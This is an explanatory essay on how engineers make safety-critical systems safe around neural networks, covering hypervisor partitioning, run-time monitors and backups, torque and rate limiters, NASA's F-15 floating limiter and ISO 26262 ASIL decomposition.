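# Architectural partitioning and dissimilar redundancy around learned components

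## Why assurance is moved from the network to the system around it

Architectural partitioning and dissimilar redundancy are ways of building a safe machine around a part that nobody can show to be safe. Partitioning separates the memory, processor time and communication of software components so that one cannot disturb another. Dissimilar redundancy gives a single safety task to two or more channels, each a complete path from sensing to command or shutdown. Engineers build the channels differently so that one design error does not defeat them all. The 1996 edition of ARP 4754, the aerospace industry's guide to developing civil aircraft, already listed partitioned and dissimilar designs among its architectural patterns (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, 2023). Engineers now apply both ideas to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training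 on data. These are usually neural networks whose training ends before the product goes into use.

In a car with no human driver ready to take over, a neural network might turn camera images into a steering angle and a braking force many times a second. The manufacturer has to convince an assessor that the car is acceptably safe. It could try to show that the network is right in every situation that matters, or it could assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and show that the rest of the car keeps those errors from hurting anyone. The methods that certify ordinary safety-critical software would suit the first strategy, but they largely don't work on neural networks.

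### What assurance of ordinary software consists of

Safety in this field means tolerable risk. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe once its risk is below a level that society accepts. To reach that level, engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, write safety requirements to address them, design to those requirements and collect evidence that the design meets them. The safety case is the structured argument that connects this evidence to the claim that the system is safe.

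For software, much of the evidence is a chain of documents. Suppose a conventional program controls a car's brakes. One hazard is sudden full braking on an open motorway. A requirement limits when the program may command full braking, a design element implements the requirement, and particular lines of code implement the design element. An assessor can follow the chain from hazard to code and back. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, and a tool records which statements and branches of the code the tests execute, a measure called structural coverage. If no test reaches some piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, sort what engineers have to show into intent (the requirements capture what people want from the system), correctness (the implementation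 meets the requirements) and innocuity (anything the implementation does beyond them causes no unacceptable harm).

All this work targets systematic faults, which are errors of specification, design or coding. Random faults arise in hardware, when a chip ages or radiation flips a bit. Engineers can measure their rate, and a second identical unit is a good defence because they tend to strike different copies at different moments. A systematic fault is present in every copy, and every copy fails when the triggering input arrives, so a second identical unit gives no protection. Standards therefore require rigorous processes to guard against systematic faults, with more rigour where more is at stake.

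The grades are called integrity levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has Safety Integrity Levels from 1 to 4; the National Academies suggest level 1 for traffic lights and level 4 for the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. It uses the label QM, for quality management, for anything that needs no special safety process. Civil aviation has Design Assurance Levels (DAL) from E to A, with A the strictest. Each field also has rules for dividing a level between components.

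### Why trained weights do not supply it

A neural network breaks the chain of traceable requirements near the top. ISO 26262 assumes that each component's behaviour is fully specified, so that engineers can verify every refinement against the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that a training set violates this assumption because it is necessarily incomplete. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear enough requirement, and it traces up to a hazard. Below it are the labelled images and then millions of numerical weights, none of which implements a requirement that an assessor could name. Probably nobody could write the missing specification, because people seem to grasp a category such as "pedestrian" partly through examples and only partly through rules. Partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, can filter out some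 false detections. The car uses a neural network because of this same difficulty, since programmers cannot hand-code a category they cannot specify.

Structural coverage is also weak evidence that a network behaves correctly, because the program that runs it is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and a single camera image executes nearly all of it. Full coverage of that code shows that the arithmetic works, but the weights determine the behaviour that matters. Some techniques on ISO 26262's list, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, have no counterpart in a trained model. However, Salay and colleagues found that black-box methods, such as tests at the boundaries of the input range, carry over unchanged.

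Black-box testing alone cannot show that a component's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it gets through t hours of testing without a failure is e^(−λt). To support the claim that λ is below 10⁻⁹ with 95 per cent confidence, the tests must run for about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 340,000 years, without a single failure. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that testing cannot demonstrate rates this low. This is also true of conventional software, which is why its safety case relies so heavily on other evidence that a network lacks.

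Measured error rates are far from the target. The National Academies compared an accuracy of 97.0 per cent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with an expected error rate of 10⁻⁹ for a safety-critical system. The comparison is loose because the first figure is per image while the second is usually per hour, one misread frame seldom sends a car off the road, and the ImageNet result comes from a 2019 paper. But even a network with a tenth of those errors would have an error rate three million times the target.

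The remaining option is mathematical proof. Verification tools can prove for some networks that no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters the classification. Researchers benchmark these tools on small image collections, and the National Academies judged that, as of the end of 2024, the tools were orders of magnitude short of handling the networks that perception systems use. The property they prove is also narrow. Fog and snow are not small changes to pixels, and nobody knows how to formally specify what it means for an image to contain a car.

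### Engineering with a part that will sometimes be wrong

The committee therefore wants engineers to design systems that reach the target failure rate even though their learned components cannot. It keeps the usual sequence of requirements, implementation and verification, but changes the work within each phase. Designers first divide the operational domain, the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto a motorway. For every scenario and every learned component, they specify how much training data they need and along which dimensions it must vary. They also set an accuracy target, which the National Academies treat as a trade-off between the cost of more data and the cost of mitigating the component's errors elsewhere in the architecture.

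Each learned component should also have a detector for novel inputs and a calibrated measure of its uncertainty, so that predictions given a probability of 0.99 are right 99 times in 100. Another detector checks whether the car is still inside its operational domain. A separate team collects its own data for verification. The car also adjusts its driving when uncertainty is high. For example, if the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car slows down as it approaches, which leaves more room for error and may give the cameras a better view.

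Much of this machinery is itself learned. A detector that uses computer vision to look for fog will make mistakes like any other vision component. Novelty detection assumes that the training data vary in every direction that matters, which the National Academies committee concedes nobody can check before deployment. The committee calls for both systems that tolerate imperfect components and components redesigned so that their accuracy holds at verified levels throughout the operational domain. It also warns that supplementary safeguards may not fully make up for a model that degrades or fails to recognise something. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour the system-level approach more firmly. They complain that attention has drifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and think that it should move back.

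### Systems that may stop and systems that must keep working

What the rest of the car has to do when the network fails depends on whether the car may simply stop. Automotive engineers have used the relevant terms loosely, and Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, propose definitions that separate them. A safe state is a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. The rest follows from what the system does in the presence of a given combination of faults:

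| Term | Does the function continue? | Does the system stay in a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes, with at least nominal performance | Yes |
| Fail-degraded | Yes, with less than nominal performance | Yes |
| Fail-safe | No, the system moves to a well-defined condition | Yes |
| Fail-unsafe | Either way | No |

One example is a steering system with two electric motors on one rack. If motor A develops a fault and exerts no torque, motor A is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque that the car nominally needs, and fail-degraded if B supplies less, but enough to drive safely. Each label applies only to a particular combination of faults. Engineers often assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a single combination that they have not covered is enough to invalidate a label for the whole system.

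The same car can need different failure behaviour at different levels. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes six seconds and 90 metres to stop, and it must be steered throughout. So the driving function may be fail-safe, giving up the journey and stopping the car, but the steering and braking beneath it must keep working. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup must keep it flying. Even on the road, stopping does not guarantee safety, for example if the car stops in the fast lane. Stolte and colleagues note that a "minimal risk condition", the standards' term for the state an automated car ends up in when it cannot complete a trip, may still exceed the accepted risk.

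All these definitions assume a fault. A network that misreads a scene may have no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, since every chip works and the code does what its programmers intended. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation they cannot handle. A wrong steering command is equally dangerous whether or not a fault caused it, so the architecture has to deal with both cases.

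### The parts around the network

The simplest design connects the network directly to the steering and brakes, so every safety requirement of the driving function applies to the network. Fenn and colleagues think this single-channel design is unlikely to be acceptable unless those requirements are minimal.

A first improvement is to add a monitor, which determines at run time whether the learned component may stay in control. In the car, it could be a conventional program that uses radar distances to reject any command that would leave too little room to stop. A monitor alone can only cut the network off, and a car at speed with no commands is no safer than one with bad commands. The design therefore also needs a backup, a conventionally assured controller that, in this car, holds the lane and brakes to a standstill. The switching logic is the rule for passing control from the network to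 the backup, together with the code that implements it. In each control cycle, the network outputs a command, the monitor checks it, and the switching logic either forwards it to the actuators or hands control to the backup.

Stolte and colleagues describe a design of this kind in the German research project UNICAR*agil*. One subsystem perceives the road and plans the normal trajectory. A second, named Safe Halt, can bring the vehicle to an emergency stop. A trajectory selection component is placed between these two subsystems and the steering and brakes.

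### The safety argument in four premises

A manufacturer that builds the car this way can argue that it is safe without claiming that the network is correct. The argument needs four premises.

1. *Containment.* The network can cause harm only along a path that the design bounds or checks. In the car, its commands reach the steering only through the switching logic, and it can neither overwrite the monitor's memory nor starve the backup of processor time. A limiter may also reduce its control authority, the range of commands it can impose, for instance by capping the steering angle at high speed.
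2. *Competence.* The assured parts can keep the car safe without the network. When the backup takes over, the car must be in a state from which the backup can still save it; the set of all such states is the recoverable set.
3. *Switching.* Control passes in time, and only when it should. A handover that comes too late leaves the backup with a collision it cannot avoid, and a needless one may bring the car to a halt in fast traffic.
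4. *Independence.* Whatever defeats the network does not also defeat the assured parts. If low sun blinds the camera, the monitor must not be relying on the same camera. Dependence can also enter through data. Safe Halt follows an emergency path that the normal driving subsystem computes, so an error in that subsystem's picture of the road could affect both.

Fenn and colleagues give overlapping conditions for run-time assurance, the wider family of designs that keep a system safe during operation by switching or by correcting commands. When the surrounding parts have the highest assurance level, they must detect every failure of the learned function under all operating conditions, and no such failure may cause the monitor to fail.

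If all four premises hold, a dangerous command from the network leads to a correction or a handover, and the car's safety depends on the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. These are conventional software whose requirements engineers can trace to code. The safety claim therefore does not include the network's error rate. A worse network makes the car stop more often but does not make it more dangerous.

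Engineers can usually establish the premises only to some degree, so the network's error rate still matters, though less than it would without the surrounding system. Suppose that the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and that in one such case in 10,000 the monitor misses the command or the backup can't cope. The network then causes one accident in ten million hours, in addition to any harm the assured parts cause on their own. The manufacturer has to defend only the figure of once in 1,000 hours for the network itself, which about 3,000 failure-free hours of representative testing would support. Bloomfield and Rushby see this as the attraction of placing guards around opaque components, since weak assumptions about the learned part can then support strong assurance of the system. The multiplication is valid only if the figure of one in 10,000 holds in the specific situations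 where the network goes wrong, and the manufacturer needs separate evidence for that.

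## Partitioning and limits on control authority

Under the containment premise, a network can cause harm only along a path that the design bounds or checks. The program that runs the network might violate this premise by writing past the end of an array and overwriting the monitor's braking threshold, or by holding the processor so long that the backup can't run on time. Partitioning protects the monitor and the backup from these faults. But the program might also run correctly while the network outputs, on time and in the right format, a steering command that sends the car into a crash barrier. Partitioning would not stop that command, so the design also needs a limit on the network's control authority.

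Partitioning and limits on control authority cannot replace each other, though people often merge them. A limiter is usually software too, and it works only if the network's program cannot overwrite it.

Partitions provide what ISO 26262 calls "freedom from interference", which means that no failure in one component cascades into another and causes it to violate a safety requirement. This matters most when components with different integrity levels share a computer. Without freedom from interference, all the software on that computer has to meet the strictest level that applies to any of it. In a car with a learned component, that would include the neural network, the framework that executes it and the operating system underneath.

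### Memory, time and communication

A type-1 hypervisor is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each operating system above it a virtual machine with its own share of the computer. A partitioned operating system similarly divides the computer among applications that run on a single kernel. In aviation, such systems commonly follow the ARINC 653 standard.

Both separate memory using the processor's address translation. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical ones through a table. The hypervisor keeps a table that the operating systems above it cannot change, and the table for the network's virtual machine has no entry for the monitor's memory. The processor therefore blocks any attempt by that virtual machine to write there and alerts the hypervisor, even if the whole of Linux has gone wrong. Ethernet controllers and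 accelerators can write to memory without using the processor's table, so they need their own translation unit.

ARINC 653 divides processor time among programs with a fixed, repeating schedule. In a 20-millisecond cycle, for example, the monitor might get the first 5 milliseconds and the network's program the next 12. A hardware timer then interrupts the network's program whether or not it has finished. On a multicore chip, a hypervisor can instead permanently assign some cores to each virtual machine.

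The engineers define every communication channel in advance. A typical channel runs in one direction and holds a single message, which the next message overwrites. The receiver reads at its own pace, because if it waited for the sender, a stalled neural network could also stall the monitor. Before using a message, the receiver checks how old it is and whether its values are in range.

### A network and its monitor on one chip

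*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026; preprint September 2025) describes a design of this kind from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. It treats neural networks as untrustworthy by definition, and the software around them as untrustworthy too. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are large, depend on many third-party libraries and run on Linux, and their developers did not follow safety-critical programming practices. A hypervisor called CLARE therefore splits one AMD chip into two domains. The "rich" domain contains Linux and the network. The "safe" domain contains the monitor, the software that reads the safety-relevant sensors and drives the motors, and a simple controller that can take over from the network.

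The team built the design twice. The first version balances a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motor keeps moving the arm beneath it. The rich domain has three processor cores and 2 GB of memory, and the safe domain has one core, 256 MB and a small real-time operating system. The network has only 769 parameters and cannot access any device in the control loop. Every 4 milliseconds, the safe domain measures the angles, sends them to the network through one port, reads the network's command from another and sets the motor voltage. When somebody pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the simple controller until the rod was nearly upright again.

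Over 10,000 samples, a round trip from the safe domain to the network, including the network's computation, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest met the 4-millisecond deadline by 24 microseconds. At one sample per cycle, 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run could well include a missed deadline. The design does not depend on the network meeting the deadline, though, because the monitor also checks whether the network's port contains a fresh message. The safe domain's own steps that the team timed each took at most 4 microseconds.

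The second version drives a small rover along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. The engineers had to divide the devices as well as the cores. The lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and the motors belong to the safe domain, while the camera and the internet connection belong to the rich domain. Two one-way buffers connect the domains. In over 99 per cent of 10,000 trials, a 64-byte message made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less, a negligible delay compared with the rover's 100-millisecond cycle.

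The rover also shows a limit of partitioning, which can keep the network's errors out of the safe domain but doesn't improve the software in that domain. The safe domain needed drivers for the lidar and the motors, so the team put a stripped-down Linux there too, along with ROS 2, a widely used robotics middleware. Nesti and colleagues report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is so intricate.

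The experiments are also weak evidence for the isolation between domains. In what the team calls a simulated attack, an outside user doubled the network's speed commands through an input the engineers had provided for the purpose. The doubled commands crossed the partition as ordinary messages, so the experiment tested the limits on the rover's speed and not the isolation. The case for the isolation rests on the hypervisor's design. Three of the seven authors hold equity in Accelerat, which develops the hypervisor.

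### What the partitions still share

Two virtual machines on one chip can have separate memory regions and separate cores and still compete for the path between the cores and main memory. For example, if the monitor's task makes 20,000 accesses to main memory per cycle and each takes 100 nanoseconds, the accesses take 2 milliseconds in total. If a large network on the neighbouring cores floods the memory controller with requests and each access now takes 300 nanoseconds, the same task needs 6 milliseconds and misses a 4-millisecond deadline, even though the network has not written to forbidden memory or used time on the monitor's core. A shared cache causes a similar problem, because the network's data push the monitor's data out.

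CLARE can counter both problems by reserving parts of the cache for each domain and by reserving memory bandwidth. A common way to reserve bandwidth is to count each core's memory accesses and pause any core that exceeds its budget. This budget covers only the processor cores, so a graphics processor or other accelerator, which generates its own memory traffic, needs a separate hardware regulator.

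Designers optimise accelerators for average speed rather than the worst case, so response times vary a lot. Nesti and colleagues note that the variation grows when several networks share one accelerator. If the monitor also needs the accelerator, for instance to process lidar data, it may have to wait for a long job from the network to finish. The Sant'Anna team avoided these problems because both of its networks were small enough to run on ordinary cores. It leaves accelerated networks to future work and expects them to require a comprehensive timing analysis. A perception network for a road car would need an accelerator, so the published timings do not apply to it.

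Power and heat are even harder to partition in software. A heavy computation can heat the chip until it lowers its clock frequency, which may slow the monitor's core along with the network's. A dip in a shared power supply can reset both domains at once. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for European space projects, therefore advises limiting the hardware that the learned component shares with its safeguards, including power supply, memory and data interfaces. This advice applies to category B software, the second most critical class. Following it fully would mean using two separate computers, but a small drone or satellite may not have the space, energy or weight allowance for both. Hardware that can disable the network and its safeguards together is also a problem for the independence premise.

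### A torque cap in lane keeping

Suppose that the partition works and only the network's command leaves it. A car is keeping its lane at 30 metres per second, and a limiter caps the network's torque on the steering wheel at 3 newton metres (Nm). On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is about 16 newtons at the rim, roughly the force needed to hold up a 1.6-kilogram bag. An attentive driver can easily overpower it.

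The cap's effectiveness depends on how quickly an error carries the car out of its lane. For illustration, assume that each newton metre of wrong torque accelerates the car sideways at 0.5 metres per second squared, and that a centred car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At a constant sideways acceleration *a*, the car reaches the line after √(2 × 0.85 / *a*) seconds. The last column of the table adds a rate limit of 1.5 Nm per second on changes in torque.

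| Error by the network | No limit | 3 Nm cap | 3 Nm cap and rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden 8 Nm to one side | 0.7 s | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Constant 0.2 Nm to one side | 4.1 s | 4.1 s | 4.2 s |
| No torque in a bend of 1,000 m radius | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.9 s |

The steering cap prevents swerves too violent for a driver to counteract. By itself, it adds only 0.4 seconds before the car crosses the line, so the argument for it depends on a driver with hands on the wheel to correct the steering. In a car without a driver, the cap only gives the monitor and the backup slightly longer to react.

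The cap does not prevent the small error. A bias of 0.2 Nm is one fifteenth of the limit, yet it takes the car over the line within about four seconds. A driver who is watching the road will correct it without much thought, but one who has looked down at a phone may not. The cap also does not prevent the error in the bend, where the car needs 1.8 Nm to follow the curve and the network supplies none, because zero torque is within any cap.

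Lowering the cap would not help much either, because the network needs torque to steer through bends. At this speed, 3 Nm is enough for bends with a radius of 600 metres or more, and a lower cap would rule out some gentler bends as well. Rate limits also restrict useful steering. At 1.5 Nm per second, the network takes four seconds to go from full torque on one side to full torque on the other, which is a long time when correcting a mistake.

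A limit that depends on the system's state can do better than a fixed cap. If the car is close to the left line, for example, the limiter could block any torque that would move it further left. This catches the slow drift without restricting steering while the car is centred. But unlike a fixed cap, it requires a second, trustworthy way to detect the lane, because the limiter can't rely on the network's own estimate.

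The Sant'Anna rover uses limits of this kind, which its safe domain applies using simple distance measurements from the lidar. Far from any obstacle, the safe controller passes the network's speed command unchanged. It caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in a first zone closer to an obstacle, and at 1 metre per second in a second zone. In a third zone the rover stops, and a human has to acknowledge the stop before the network may drive again. To check the zone distances, the team drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the limits slowed it in time. In the simulated attack, where the network could command up to 2 metres per second, the caps took effect in the bends and on a straight where the rover had begun to weave. The rover finished the course without a safety stop.

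In normal operation, the two intermediate caps had no effect because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, so only the stop could intervene. The team also made the side zones smaller than caution would suggest, because the corridor is about two metres wide and larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly.

### The floating limiter on NASA's F-15

NASA faced the same choice between limits in a piloted aircraft. In 2006, its Dryden Flight Research Center flew a heavily modified F-15 with a neural network in the control loop, as Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. Unlike most networks in safety-related products, this one kept learning in flight. It added corrections to the commands of a conventional control law to help the pilot control a damaged aircraft. The engineers simulated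 damage, for instance by freezing one of the stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and much of the roll.

The network ran on a single research computer with no redundant copy. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) explains that the limits on the network's authority and the safety monitors were in the separate flight-critical processor. The engineers also capped the network's weights, which restricted how large its corrections could grow.

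The engineers worried most about a hardover, in which a wrong command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The pilots wanted any disengagement to add no more than 2 g of vertical and 0.5 g of sideways acceleration to trimmed flight. The first monitor compared the aircraft's motion with fixed limits and returned control to the conventional laws if any value went out of range. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that when the engineers inserted a pitch-up hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g. After a hardover in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not react, although the aircraft's response was unacceptable.

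The monitor failed because it measured the aircraft's motion, and by the time the motion was excessive it was too late. The replacement, called the floating limiter, acts on the command before it reaches the control surfaces. In the same pitch test, it held the peak to about 2.3 g. It works as follows:

1. A window surrounds the network's current command. Within the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators can follow.
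2. The window slowly drifts to re-centre itself on the command, so the network can build up a large correction if it does so gradually.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction and reaches the edge of the window, the limiter holds it to the drift rate of the edge, starts a counter and signals the network to stop learning.
4. If the command stays at the edge for too long (0.1 seconds in pitch, 0.25 in roll and yaw), the limiter disengages the network.
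5. Beyond a fixed outer range, it disengages the network immediately.

This combines a fixed limit with a rate limit that applies only to sustained movement. The engineers also varied the drift rate, which was very low when the network first engaged, rose once a simulated failure occurred and changed again three seconds later. In pitch, with a stabilator frozen at its trimmed position, the three settings were 1, 50 and 90 degrees per second cubed.

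These settings depended on the type and size of the failure. The engineers knew both in the tests because they had chosen the failure, but they would not be given this information about real damage. The network was supposed to work without any information about what had broken, but its limiter had that information, so the results are weaker evidence about unforeseen damage than the project's purpose might suggest. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, writing that the system as a whole needed so much tuning that it contradicts the promise of robustness to unforeseen failures.

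Before flying, the team simulated demanding manoeuvres, inserting one hardover per run at a different half-second, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. If any run loaded the structure beyond 80 per cent of its design limit, the team did not fly that condition unless further analysis cleared it. In one simulated case with a canard failure (canards are small wings near the nose), a hardover produced about 2.5 g with the floating limiter. Without it, the hardover produced 11 g and would have loaded the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit.

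In flight, the limiter never disengaged the network needlessly under normal piloting, but it did a few times when the pilots flew aggressively. This is good evidence that the limits left the network enough authority. The evidence that they would contain a hardover comes from the simulations.

The flights also showed that a network can improve some aspects of handling and worsen others while staying within its limits. With a frozen stabilator, Bomben and colleagues found that the network relieved some of the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll, but made the aircraft much more prone to pilot-induced oscillation in pitch, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, who analysed the formation flights, report a generally better pitch response and a tendency to oscillate in roll. On a handling scale where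 1 is best and 10 is worst, one pilot's rating for lining up on a target in a 3 g turn improved from 5 to 3 when the network was on. For a slightly different stabilator position, the other pilot's pitch rating for the same task worsened from 2 to 5. The floating limiter is designed to pass quick changes that do not persist in one direction, so it offers little protection against an oscillation that stays inside the window.

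Ideally, a limiter would restrict the structural loads that can break the aircraft. Bomben and colleagues tried this with a model that predicted 45 component loads, but the flight control processor did not have enough memory to run it. In retrospect, they judged that the model was not accurate enough to serve as an onboard monitor anyway. State-dependent limits need an accurate estimate of the state, and the most useful estimate may be the hardest to obtain.

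### Commands that never come

The dangerous outputs discussed so far have mostly been commands that are too large, too fast or wrong for the situation. ECSS describes a more general scheme called a safety cage, a set of rules that block every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one. Each rule has a condition and an intervention, which is either an inhibition or an action. An inhibition prevents a change, for example by blocking a command that would raise the pressure in a propulsion pipe above its limit. An action forces a change. Caps and rate limits are inhibitions, so they work only when there is a change to prevent.

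In the ECSS handbook's main example, a network estimates a lander's distance from the surface of the Moon, and the lander uses the estimate to decide when to fire its engines. Firing too early wastes fuel, but the mission can probably still succeed. Firing too late destroys the lander, and no limit on the engine command can prevent this, because the fatal error is the absence of a command when one is needed. ECSS suggests redundant sensors and a classical distance algorithm that runs in parallel with the network, plus a component that arbitrates between the two and gives the classical algorithm more weight as the lander descends. It advises against using a second learned model as the safeguard.

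Emergency braking on the road is a harder case of the same problem, because the network that decides whether to brake needs full authority over the brakes. If a limiter capped braking at 2 metres per second squared to make false alarms less dangerous, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need 225 metres to stop, compared with 90 metres at 5 metres per second squared. A state-dependent limit could permit hard braking only when a radar confirms the obstacle. That would prevent some needless stops, but if the radar missed a real obstacle, the limiter would block the hard braking that the network had correctly commanded.

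If the network overlooks a pedestrian, its output is zero braking, which satisfies every limit on size, rate or duration. Only another part of the car that brakes on its own evidence can help. The Sant'Anna rover has such a part, a lidar check. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the check triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle, whatever the network was commanding. In an empty corridor, distance to the nearest object is enough to justify stopping. A road car routinely passes close to parked vehicles, barriers and people on the pavement, so a rule that simple would either stop it constantly or react too late. The assured part therefore has to recognise for itself which objects the car is about to hit, and the safety requirement to brake then falls on that part.

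## ASIL decomposition and assurance levels in aviation

When an assured part takes over a safety requirement from a neural network, engineers must record the transfer in a form that an assessor can check, and they use integrity levels to do so. They give the strict level to the assured part, such as a limiter, monitor or lidar check, and a lower level or none to the network. The car industry calls this ASIL decomposition. Aircraft makers follow similar rules for Design Assurance Levels, but those rules set a minimum level for the less assured part.

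### How a requirement gets its level

An ASIL applies to a requirement, and a component inherits its ASIL from the requirements it must meet. Engineers begin with a hazardous event, such as a driverless car steering out of its lane on a motorway, and rate its severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S1 (light to moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm.

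ISO 26262 uses a lookup table to turn the ratings into a level. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) reprint the table in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Its entries match the sum of the class numbers, where 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The motorway event scores 3 + 4 + 3, so it gets ASIL D. If an alert driver could easily correct the steering (C1), the same event would get ASIL B.

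A safety goal inherits the ASIL of the hazardous event it is meant to prevent, and every requirement derived from that goal inherits the same level. Without decomposition, the network that computes the steering command also inherits ASIL D.

### The permitted splits

Part 9 of ISO 26262 allows engineers to replace one requirement with two redundant requirements at lower levels:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
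|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets is the original level, so a component at B(D) needs ASIL B development methods but serves a goal rated D. Whatever the split, engineers have to integrate the two parts and test them together at the original level. The targets for random hardware faults also stay the same, usually fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for ASIL D.

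If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, every permitted split preserves the total. This makes the table easy to remember, but the sums are not probability calculations, because ISO 26262 assigns no failure rate to design errors. The B(D) + B(D) split reflects a judgement that two separate, moderately rigorous developments are about as unlikely to let the same dangerous error through as one highly rigorous development.

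For a learned component, D(D) + QM(D) is the attractive way to split an ASIL D requirement, because the network, at QM, needs no special safety process. Every other split gives the network at least ASIL A, and trained weights can't be traced to the software requirements that come with an ASIL.

Each of the two parts must satisfy the original requirement by itself. A camera program that detects obstacles and a brake program that acts on the detections do not qualify, because the car fails to stop if either program fails. Both programs therefore keep the full level. If one part performs the function and the other only guards it, the guard should get the higher level.

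### Dependent failures

The two parts must also be independent. Partitions provide only freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one part cannot cause the other to fail. Independence also rules out common-cause failures, in which one event disables both parts directly.

Engineers look for cascades and common causes in a dependent failure analysis. They go through everything the two parts share. For every plausible cause of a joint failure, they either remove the cause or control it with a measure that meets the original ASIL. For a network and its monitor, they would look at:

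- resources, such as a power supply or a clock;
- information, such as a camera image or a map that both parts read;
- surroundings, such as heat or electrical interference that reaches both circuit boards;
- origins, such as a common specification, compiler or supplier or, if the monitor is also learned, a common set of labelled images.

Running two copies of one program therefore earns no reduction.

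The analysis can rule out only causes that somebody has thought of, and it does not measure how often the two parts fail on the same input. This is a serious gap for perception, because in experiments, separately developed channels have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### A steering limit splits cleanly

In the lane-keeping example, a limiter capped the network's torque on the steering wheel at 3 Nm. If engineers rate this cap ASIL D, they can assign the requirement to the network at QM(D) and to the limiter at D(D).

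The limiter meets the requirement by itself. It compares one number with another and cuts off any excess, so it works the same way whatever the network sends. The program is short enough for an assessor to trace line by line, and engineers can test it at every boundary.

The network can also meet the requirement alone. Its last layer might use the hyperbolic tangent, whose values always lie between −1 and 1. If the program multiplies the result by 3 Nm, no choice of weights can produce a request larger than 3 Nm in either direction. A bug in the framework or a flipped bit could still produce one, and QM gives no assurance against either.

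The dependent failure analysis shows that both programs would fail at once if they read the limit from the same configuration file and someone had typed 30 instead of 3. The limiter therefore needs its own copy of the limit, which engineers review at ASIL D. The steering motor might also deliver more torque than the limiter commands, so the D(D) part has to include a torque sensor and a way to cut the motor's power.

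The requirement splits this cleanly because it concerns a single number that the limiter can read directly. The earlier calculation showed that a car can still leave its lane with 0.2 Nm of torque, so a driverless car also needs a requirement to stay in its lane. A D(D) part for that requirement would have to find the lane by itself.

### Braking for a pedestrian does not

The requirement to brake for every pedestrian whom the car would otherwise hit is much harder to split. With the network at QM(D), the other part has to satisfy the requirement by itself, so its software must detect pedestrians wherever the car is supposed to drive and also meet the strictest level. If engineers could write that software, they would hardly need the network. Splitting the requirement into B(D) + B(D) doesn't help, because two networks with different sensors would each need the evidence for ASIL B, and each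 would still have to detect every pedestrian alone.

Engineers can try to rewrite the requirement so that it no longer mentions pedestrians. A lidar program written in conventional code can brake for any solid object in the car's path without identifying it.

On a road, the difficulty is timing. A car at 50 kilometres per hour that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop. At constant speed it would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.8 metres. To stop for someone who walks out from the side, the program may therefore have to start braking while the person is still 2.8 metres outside the car's path. At 30 kilometres per hour, the distance is still 2 metres. People on pavements often stand this close to traffic, so the program would have to distinguish someone about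 to step out from someone waiting for a bus, which is the kind of task engineers wanted a network for in the first place.

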